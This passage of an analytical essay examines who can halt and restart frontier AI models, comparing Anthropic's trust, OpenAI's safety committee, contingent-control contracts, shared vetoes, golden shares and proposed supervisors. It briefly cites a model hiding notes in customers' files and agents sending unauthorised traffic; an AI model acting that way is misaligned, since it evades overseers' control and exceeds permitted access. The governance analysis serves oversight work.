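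The company can enforce the trust's rules, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this as one reason for concern and argues that Anthropic has not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The enforcement right is probably the lesser concern, because a trust without beneficiaries needs somebody who can take trustees to court, and the right should matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. But the people whom a dangerous model might hurt do not have that right, so they cannot sue trustees who do nothing.

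### From a trustee's worry to a stopped model

Suppose a trustee hears about the hidden notes in customers' files and thinks the model should go offline. She cannot order this, so she has to persuade her fellow trustees, who then have to persuade the directors. The directors instruct the chief executive, who instructs the staff. Nobody has published a timetable for this process, so the times below are estimates.

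| Step | If people cooperate | If they resist |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees learn enough to judge | Hours, if a director or employee tells them | Weeks, if they have to press the company for records |
| Trustees agree and approach the directors | About a day | A week or more |
| Directors vote for a halt | A day or two | Weeks or months, if the trust has to replace directors |
| Chief executive gives the order | Minutes | Days or weeks, if the board has to dismiss him and find a successor |
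| Staff take the model offline | Hours | Longer, if many refuse or resign |

The estimate for the last step has some support, since Anthropic cut off every customer from two models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter in June. So a halt might take two to four days if nobody opposed it. If the chief executive did, it could take months, and he could use the time to rally employees behind him.

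Replacing a director can be slow even when nobody objects. Jay Kreps, a trust appointee, resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October, though the trust could presumably have filled it at any time. The vacancy left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the chief executive normally had the deciding vote in a tie. So the trust had the legal power to choose most of the board, but its three directors could not have passed a halt that the other three opposed.

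Even with every seat filled, four votes out of seven is the smallest possible majority. If each of the four independently has an 80 percent chance of favouring a halt, and the other three directors are opposed, the halt passes only 41 percent of the time. If one of those three has an even chance of supporting it, the chance of passing rises to 61 percent. In practice directors influence one another, so their votes would not be independent. But a trust that wants a credible power to halt has to choose directors who are very likely to agree with it in an emergency, or win over some of the others.

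Anthropic designed the trust mainly for long-range issues, not emergencies. It wrote in 2023 that it did not expect trustees to intervene in daily decisions, and that they would mainly deal with questions such as whether managers have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks. The trust may influence the company mostly because directors know it can remove them and act accordingly. Outsiders would find this hard to observe, and there is no public example of the trust removing a director or getting a model stopped.

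### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct power, because it appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them. This structure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI's nonprofit parent became the foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation. The foundation also received about 26 percent of the company's shares, then worth roughly $130 billion.

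Because a charity's assets are legally committed to its purpose, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court, but they negotiated conditions instead. Delaware's Kathy Jennings set hers out in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The conditions require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide matters of safety and security. This duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the two.

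The attorneys general also secured the role of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how the company develops and releases models. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release, even when OpenAI's written thresholds would allow the release. It therefore has something close to a residual control right over models that are about to go on sale. If engineers found the hidden notes before release, the committee could hold the model back without showing that any rule covered them. Its power over a model that customers already use is less clear, although it could probably demand a repair.

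Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Under the agreements, he sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive. At the time of the restructuring, all of the foundation's other directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, counting Kolter, would have no seat on the company's board.

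Outsiders do not know whether the committee has ever used its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had stopped a release or demanded changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential. The committee may have influenced the August 2026 pauses without OpenAI saying so, or managers may have acted before it needed to.

The committee can act faster than Anthropic's trust because it doesn't have to persuade or replace directors first. But if a halt cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation, which it could otherwise spend on charity. Committee members who care about the foundation's charitable work could weigh that loss against a halt, even if they gained nothing personally. Anthropic's trustees don't face this conflict because their share has no monetary value.

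### What trustees know and whom they answer to

Critics say that trustees depend on the company for information. Morley and colleagues reply that trustees can request anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. However, the company may refuse when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit, or to protect confidential customer information, and in the hidden-notes case the evidence is inside customers' files. According to loops, the company must also give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but a model's odd behaviour is not an action by the company. The directors the trust chooses are better placed than the trustees because Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their work, though they still need to know what to ask for.

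Expertise is a related weakness. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its first members included Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems behave as intended, but he left in 2024. In October, its three appointees on the board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A defender could answer that Narasimhan's industry has long experience of withdrawing products over safety, and that directors can hire specialists. Specialists would help most if they reported to the directors rather than to managers.

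The trust's slow process matters less than the table might suggest, because engineers can stop a run within an hour and trustees aren't expected to act that quickly. Slowness also makes a false halt less likely, since a worried trustee has to convince many people who have reason to doubt her. But if managers refuse to act, the trust offers little protection against a danger that develops over days.

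The trust's clearest advantage is its lack of a financial stake. Dario Amodei has about 245 million shares, including options and some shares that he only votes on, according to prospectus figures reported by Financial Express. At the offer price they were worth roughly $20 billion. The co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal interest in the share price, but they still run the business and want it to succeed. Trustees also have little to gain from ordering a halt on a pretext, since they sell nothing and seek no concessions from customers. They are not entirely detached, though, because the company chose the first trustees, its chief executive has a say on each new one, and a trustee who is often in the minority may lose her seat when her year ends.

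The objection that the trust is undemocratic is harder to answer. Central bankers are unelected too, but elected politicians appoint them, and a legislature can change their powers. Anthropic's trustees choose one another, and neither voters nor customers can remove them. Morley and colleagues compare the arrangement to a hospital whose directors appoint their successors, but a hospital needs a licence and must follow many detailed regulations. Anthropic defends its trust on the grounds that laws and norms haven't caught up with AI, and that stockholders, who usually elect a company's directors, have the wrong incentives when most of the harm falls on other people. That is a reasonable argument for preferring trustees to stockholders, but a weaker one for preferring them to a public regulator, and it loses force as governments acquire powers of their own. OpenAI's arrangement partly meets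 the objection, because two elected attorneys general can enforce its terms.

Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Whether a halt lasted would depend on the people who can overrule the trust, and their patience would depend on money. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it owes $69.8 billion over the next 12 months under purchase and lease commitments, also about $1.3 billion a week. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale,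 so it could survive a shutdown of all its models for several months. A two-week pause would leave little time to organise a vote against the trustees, but after six months without sales, with employees leaving for rivals and shares losing value, the founders might find it easy to get the votes.

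## Dividing the right: who may stop a model and who may restart it

Someone who can stop a model but can't prevent its restart has only part of the power to halt it. In the following two cases, people who wanted the work to continue decided when it would resume. OpenAI's managers ended each of the company's 2026 pauses, and in 1988 the Energy Department's local office approved another start of the P reactor on the same day its operators had shut it down.

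Stopping a model and restarting it call for different strengths. Whoever stops a model has to be close to it and act quickly. Stopping it by mistake usually means losing a few days of use, because the weights survive. There is more time to gather evidence before a restart, and a mistaken restart may do irreversible harm. An engineer can stop a run within an hour, but her managers have a launch date to meet, so they are badly placed to judge whether the fault is gone. An outsider with a few weeks to study the evidence may judge better.

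But the right to refuse a restart is the larger power. A body that can refuse indefinitely can turn any pause into a shutdown, so managers will be slower to pause. Suppose a model earns 10 a week. A two-day precautionary pause costs about 3. If restarting requires outside approval that takes another four weeks, the same pause costs about 43, or 15 times as much, and managers will leave models running in many doubtful cases. One remedy is to let managers restart on their own after a brief pause and to require outside approval only if a serious problem has turned up.

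### Control that moves on a signal

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, study a similar arrangement in lending, between an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things, such as running his own firm. Their contract can't settle every later decision, so it has to specify who will make the ones it leaves open.

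Suppose the investor is due all the money the firm makes, and the entrepreneur values running it at 40. In a good year, carrying on brings in 100 and selling the firm's assets brings in 120. Carrying on is better overall, because 100 plus 40 is more than 120. In a bad year, carrying on brings in 20 and selling brings in 80, so selling is better even after counting the entrepreneur's 40.

If the investor always decides, he sells even in a good year, because the entrepreneur has no money to pay him not to. If the entrepreneur always decides, he carries on in a bad year unless the investor pays him to sell. If they evenly split the 20 they gain by selling, the investor ends up with 30 in a bad year and 100 in a good one. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, he expects 65, so he won't put up the 85 needed to start the firm. But if the entrepreneur decides in good years and the investor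 in bad ones, the investor expects 90, so he funds the firm, and they make the better decision in both kinds of year.

This is contingent control. Under ordinary debt, for example, a borrower runs his firm while he keeps up the payments, and the lender can take over if he defaults. Aghion and Bolton show that this arrangement can be the best available. A comment published under the same title as their paper, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, argues that their main result needs a further condition.

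With a frontier model, managers would decide until a stated signal appeared, and another body would decide afterward. The signal might be an alert that staff could not explain within a day, a missed test, or a finding by a named evaluator. It can be much cruder than a threshold that triggers a halt, because it only changes who decides.

Suppose that 10 models in 100 are dangerous, and that the signal appears for 9 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A rule that automatically halted every model with the signal would stop 27 models, 18 of them harmless. If a body reviewed those 27 models instead, and stopped 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones, it would stop about 7 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones. Review would spare about 16 harmless models but would miss about 2 more dangerous ones.

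This arrangement is weak because an outside body would usually learn about a model's behaviour from the developer, whereas a lender sees a missed payment in his own accounts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling frontier developers, points out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026. Nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. If an outside body had relied on the engineers to interpret the traffic, its signal would have come two months late.

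Signals that reach the other body directly are safer, such as customer complaints, alerts from the cloud companies that run the model, or reports from an on-site evaluator. The AI Kill Switch Act would rely on an incident that has already happened, which is hard to hide but gives a late signal.

Control can also return to the developer. In venture capital contracts, investors often take full control if a start-up's earnings fall below a stated level, and give up most of their rights if it does very well. A developer could regain the right to restart its own models after a year without an unexplained alert. This would give its staff a reason to fix faults, but also to explain alerts away.

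### When two holders can both refuse

A developer might share control with a trust and a regulator, either of which could stop its model. Hart and Moore concluded that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. If two people each have a veto, neither can use the asset without the other's agreement. Giving one of them sole control strengthens that person's incentive to invest without weakening the other's, because the other already needed the first person's agreement.

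Shared vetoes also discourage everyone who doesn't hold one. The developer whose work is worth 50 expects 25 if one outsider can refuse to let the adapted model run. If a trust and a regulator can each refuse, it expects about 17 and will drop any project that costs more than a third of its value. The two holders can also obstruct each other. If both must approve an offline model's return, the regulator could withhold approval until the trust backed its request for early access to the next model, and the trust could withhold approval until the regulator dropped that request. If two bodies must instead agree before a model stops, each can demand something for agreeing to the halt.

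The warning assumes that holders can sell their consent. Trustees who must publish their reasons and may not accept anything in return for approval take no share of the 50. The developer still loses money when they refuse a safe model, but it has no reason to expect a demand each time its work succeeds. Commerce's consent after the Fable 5 order was closer to a sale, since Anthropic made several promises as the controls ended.

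Hart and Moore also assume that people invest in their own skills, and acknowledge that joint ownership may be better when people invest in the asset itself. Retraining is an investment in the asset, because the improvement stays in the weights whichever party leaves. Suppose a government laboratory could spend 10 on a repair that makes a model worth 30 more. If the developer alone controls the weights, it keeps the improvement without paying, so the laboratory doesn't do the work. If both have a veto, the laboratory can expect half the gain, 15, and goes ahead. This is a reasonable case for a shared veto over models that a government helps to repair, but a weaker one for giving a veto to a holder that contributes nothing to the model.

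### Three holders who make mistakes

Bargaining is only part of the problem, because holders also make mistakes. Suppose a board, a regulator and a trust each judge a model independently. Each fails to call for a halt 40 percent of the time when one is needed, and calls for one 5 percent of the time when the model is safe enough. These rates are invented, but they fit a world in which most holders are slow to act.

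If any one of them can stop the model, a needed halt fails only when all three miss it, which has a $0.4^3$, or 6.4 percent, chance of happening. A safe model stays on only if none of them stops it, so the chance of a false halt is $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14.3 percent. The chances under the other rules are calculated the same way.

| Who must call for a halt | Needed halts missed | False halts |
|---|---|---|
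| A single holder, with no others | 40% | 5% |
| Any one of the three | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| At least two of the three | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 78.4% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three holders to agree makes the power nearly useless. Whether to require one or two depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 2 models in 100 are dangerous, letting any one holder stop a model is better than requiring two only if failing to stop a dangerous model does at least 23 times as much damage as stopping a safe one. That may easily be true if a safe model is offline for a few days, but it may not be if hospitals lose for a year a model they use, unless the danger is very great.

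So any one holder could be allowed to stop a model for a few days, but two would have to agree to extend the halt. Suppose the holders use those days to investigate, and each then misses a real danger only 10 percent of the time. About 9 percent of dangerous models would stay in service or return to it, compared with 35.2 percent if two holders had to agree from the start. Fewer than 1 percent of safe models would face a long halt, although 14.3 percent would still face a short one. The improvement depends entirely on the investigation, because if the holders learned nothing during the stop and voted as before, 35.2 percent of dangerous models would still end up in service.

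These figures change if the holders depend on the same information. Suppose all three read the developer's report, and in 30 percent of dangerous cases it omits the fault, so they all miss it. In the other 70 percent, each independently misses the fault one time in seven. Each holder still misses 40 percent of dangerous cases, but under the rule that any one can stop the model, the three together now miss 30.2 percent of needed halts, not 6.4 percent. False alarms can be shared too. If 3 percent of safe models produce an alarm that convinces everybody, requiring two holders to agree can't bring false halts below 3 percent.

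Adding a fourth holder who reads the same report would reduce the share of missed halts only from 30.2 to 30.0 percent. A separate source that caught two thirds of the omissions would reduce it to about 10 percent. At Davis-Besse, a second regulator relying on the same false information from the operator would probably have made the same mistake. If several bodies are to share the power to stop a model, how each of them learns the facts therefore matters more than how many there are.

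Bodies with different information can still fail to judge independently. A regulator may leave a hard decision to the trust, while the trust leaves it to the regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require their proposed supervisor to record its decisions not to act and have them reviewed, which would make it harder for the supervisor to leave decisions to others.

### Limiting the damage of a mistaken halt

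People will accept more halts, and those with the power to stop a model will order them more readily, if a mistaken halt does less harm. One way to limit the harm is to have each halt expire unless somebody renews it. In American federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side generally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting a supervisor order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

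A stop can lapse unless two holders renew it, or last until two holders approve a restart. The two rules give different results only when somebody fails to vote. An empty seat or an absent member helps the developer under the lapsing rule, but keeps the model off under the approval rule. The developer can also gain under the lapsing rule by delaying the investigation. The lapsing rule makes sense for a first stop based on thin evidence. Once an investigation has confirmed a serious fault, the developer should have to win approval, because it is the party that can produce the missing evidence.

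A holder can also limit the damage by using graduated measures. It might demand an explanation, then a filter, then a block on new customers, and suspend all access only if these fail. Bank supervisors work like this and, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest. Frequent small decisions would also let a holder build the record that rare shutdowns cannot provide. But mild measures work only if people expect stronger ones to follow. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the most severe, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A developer can also argue at each step that the milder measure is enough, and a fast-moving danger may not allow time for that.

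Judicial review mainly protects developers against pretexts. A judge may not be able to tell whether a model is dangerous, but can ask why officials stopped one company's model and not a rival's equally capable one. A hearing before the halt can prevent losses from an unjustified order, but it delays the response and warns managers who may want to alter their records. California's proposal would have the developer obey while a court reviews the order. A sensible rule would let officials order a short stop without a judge but require a judge's approval for a long one. Courts often defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Pentagon case, so review protects developers least when officials cite national security.

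Compensation for a false halt would help a developer resist hold-up. A developer that stands to lose 120 while it waits for a court may accept terms worth 60 to get its model back. If it knew the government would have to repay the 120, it could refuse terms unrelated to the fault and wait. The pressure to settle would then fall on the government. But officials who might have to pay will hesitate to act, which raises the cost $C$ in the condition for a halt and leads to more missed halts. Paying only when the holder had no reasonable grounds would keep most of the protection against pretexts without punishing honest mistakes. Customers who lost a service would still have no remedy unless the scheme covered them too.

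Rehearsals are the easiest of these choices to adopt, and developers could begin them without anyone's permission. A rehearsed shutdown shows whether the order reaches every copy, including those that cloud companies run, and how long it takes. It also gives hospitals and banks a reason to keep a substitute ready, which makes a real halt less disruptive. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require developers to test their power to stop a model in front of independent observers, or to admit that they have neither tested nor used it. But a rehearsal shows only that staff can carry out an order, not that anyone would give it when billions of dollars are at stake.

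### What is on offer

Companies, governments and researchers have proposed several arrangements for involving people outside a developer's management. Most of these people can only report.

| Arrangement | Can it stop a model? | In use by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | No, they report | Yes, at Anthropic |
| External auditor under the White House accord | No, it reports to the company | Companies agreed to hire one by 31 December |
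| Board committee under the accord | Only if the company's board gives it that power | Due to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Government share with a veto | It could block a release or restart, if its terms covered them | In other industries; no public example at a frontier developer |
| Supervisor with stop authority | Yes, for a short list of actions | No, a proposal |

The use of embedded evaluators has advanced furthest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish some safety-relevant information because doing so would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders should see that information and publish their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six-member team has company computers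 and office space. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic may later give SecureBio more access. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and they still choose who reviews them.

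METR's team may not see customer data, so the evaluators might learn of the hidden notes only if Anthropic's staff mentioned them or the model showed the same habit in tests. Their presence would still make the staff's reports harder to ignore and give a board or a regulator a partly separate source, which the calculation suggests is worth more than another vote. If METR concluded that a model should come offline and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its view, but the model would stay on.

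The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would spread outside review to more companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent board committee receives the reports and sees that managers fix the problems. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that it is one page long and that the president called it "self-policing".

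On 3 December the White House and the signatories agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027, when companies are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls. The committee is the only layer that might stop a model over managers' objections. Its responsibility for fixing problems could include ordering a pause, but only if the full board allowed it. The accord therefore gives these committees less power than OpenAI's foundation committee, which can already stop a release. It could still be useful at companies whose directors have had no regular source of information apart from their managers.

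A government can also hold a golden share, a special share that lets it veto certain decisions without running the business. In June 2025 the American government took such a share in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or closing certain plants. Later that year U.S. Steel reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after officials threatened to use the veto.

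That veto kept a plant running. A veto over changes cannot take a model offline if the company is already running it. It can block a restart or a new release if the terms of the share list them. A golden share is therefore better suited to controlling restarts than to stopping a model, and someone else would have to order the pause.

Two European rulings suggest how to write the terms. In June 2002, the European Court of Justice struck down a French veto over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and upheld Belgian vetoes over two gas companies. The Belgian government had to object within a short fixed period, give reasons and accept review by a court, while under the French rules investors could not predict when the state would refuse. If a government's share in an AI developer came with deadlines and stated grounds for objecting, it would be harder to use for hold-up, but it would not cover dangers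 that nobody had thought to list. Hart and Moore's warning applies as well, since the government would share control of the model with the company's board and could demand something for its consent.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a supervisor with the power to block some of a developer's actions, which evaluators lack. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei offered bank supervision as a model for embedded evaluators, but that bank supervisors can issue orders and banks don't choose whether to pay them. The researchers would place an independent team in each developer, paid from a pool that all participating developers fund. Concerns would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person, whom the developer could not dismiss, could stop it from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability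 level, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox.

These are specific rights over new steps, so they leave much of the residual right with the company. The provision about agents might cover the hidden notes if the model worked as an agent, but it might not cover a similar fault in a chatbot already on sale. A wider power would cover more cases but frighten developers more. The proposal acknowledges that a stop needs rules about evidence, length and appeal, but leaves most of the details for later. Three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may gain if developers take up the idea.

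For now, they ask developers only to publish who can stop a model, who can overrule that person, and how long each model takes to build and check. The power to stop a model would come from a contract, which would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign did not slow down alone. They point to the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its own members and suspended failing ones before the United States had a central bank. But a developer that stood to lose years of work from a stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to a country the contract does not cover. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business, and expect that the supervisor's power will eventually need to be backed by statute.
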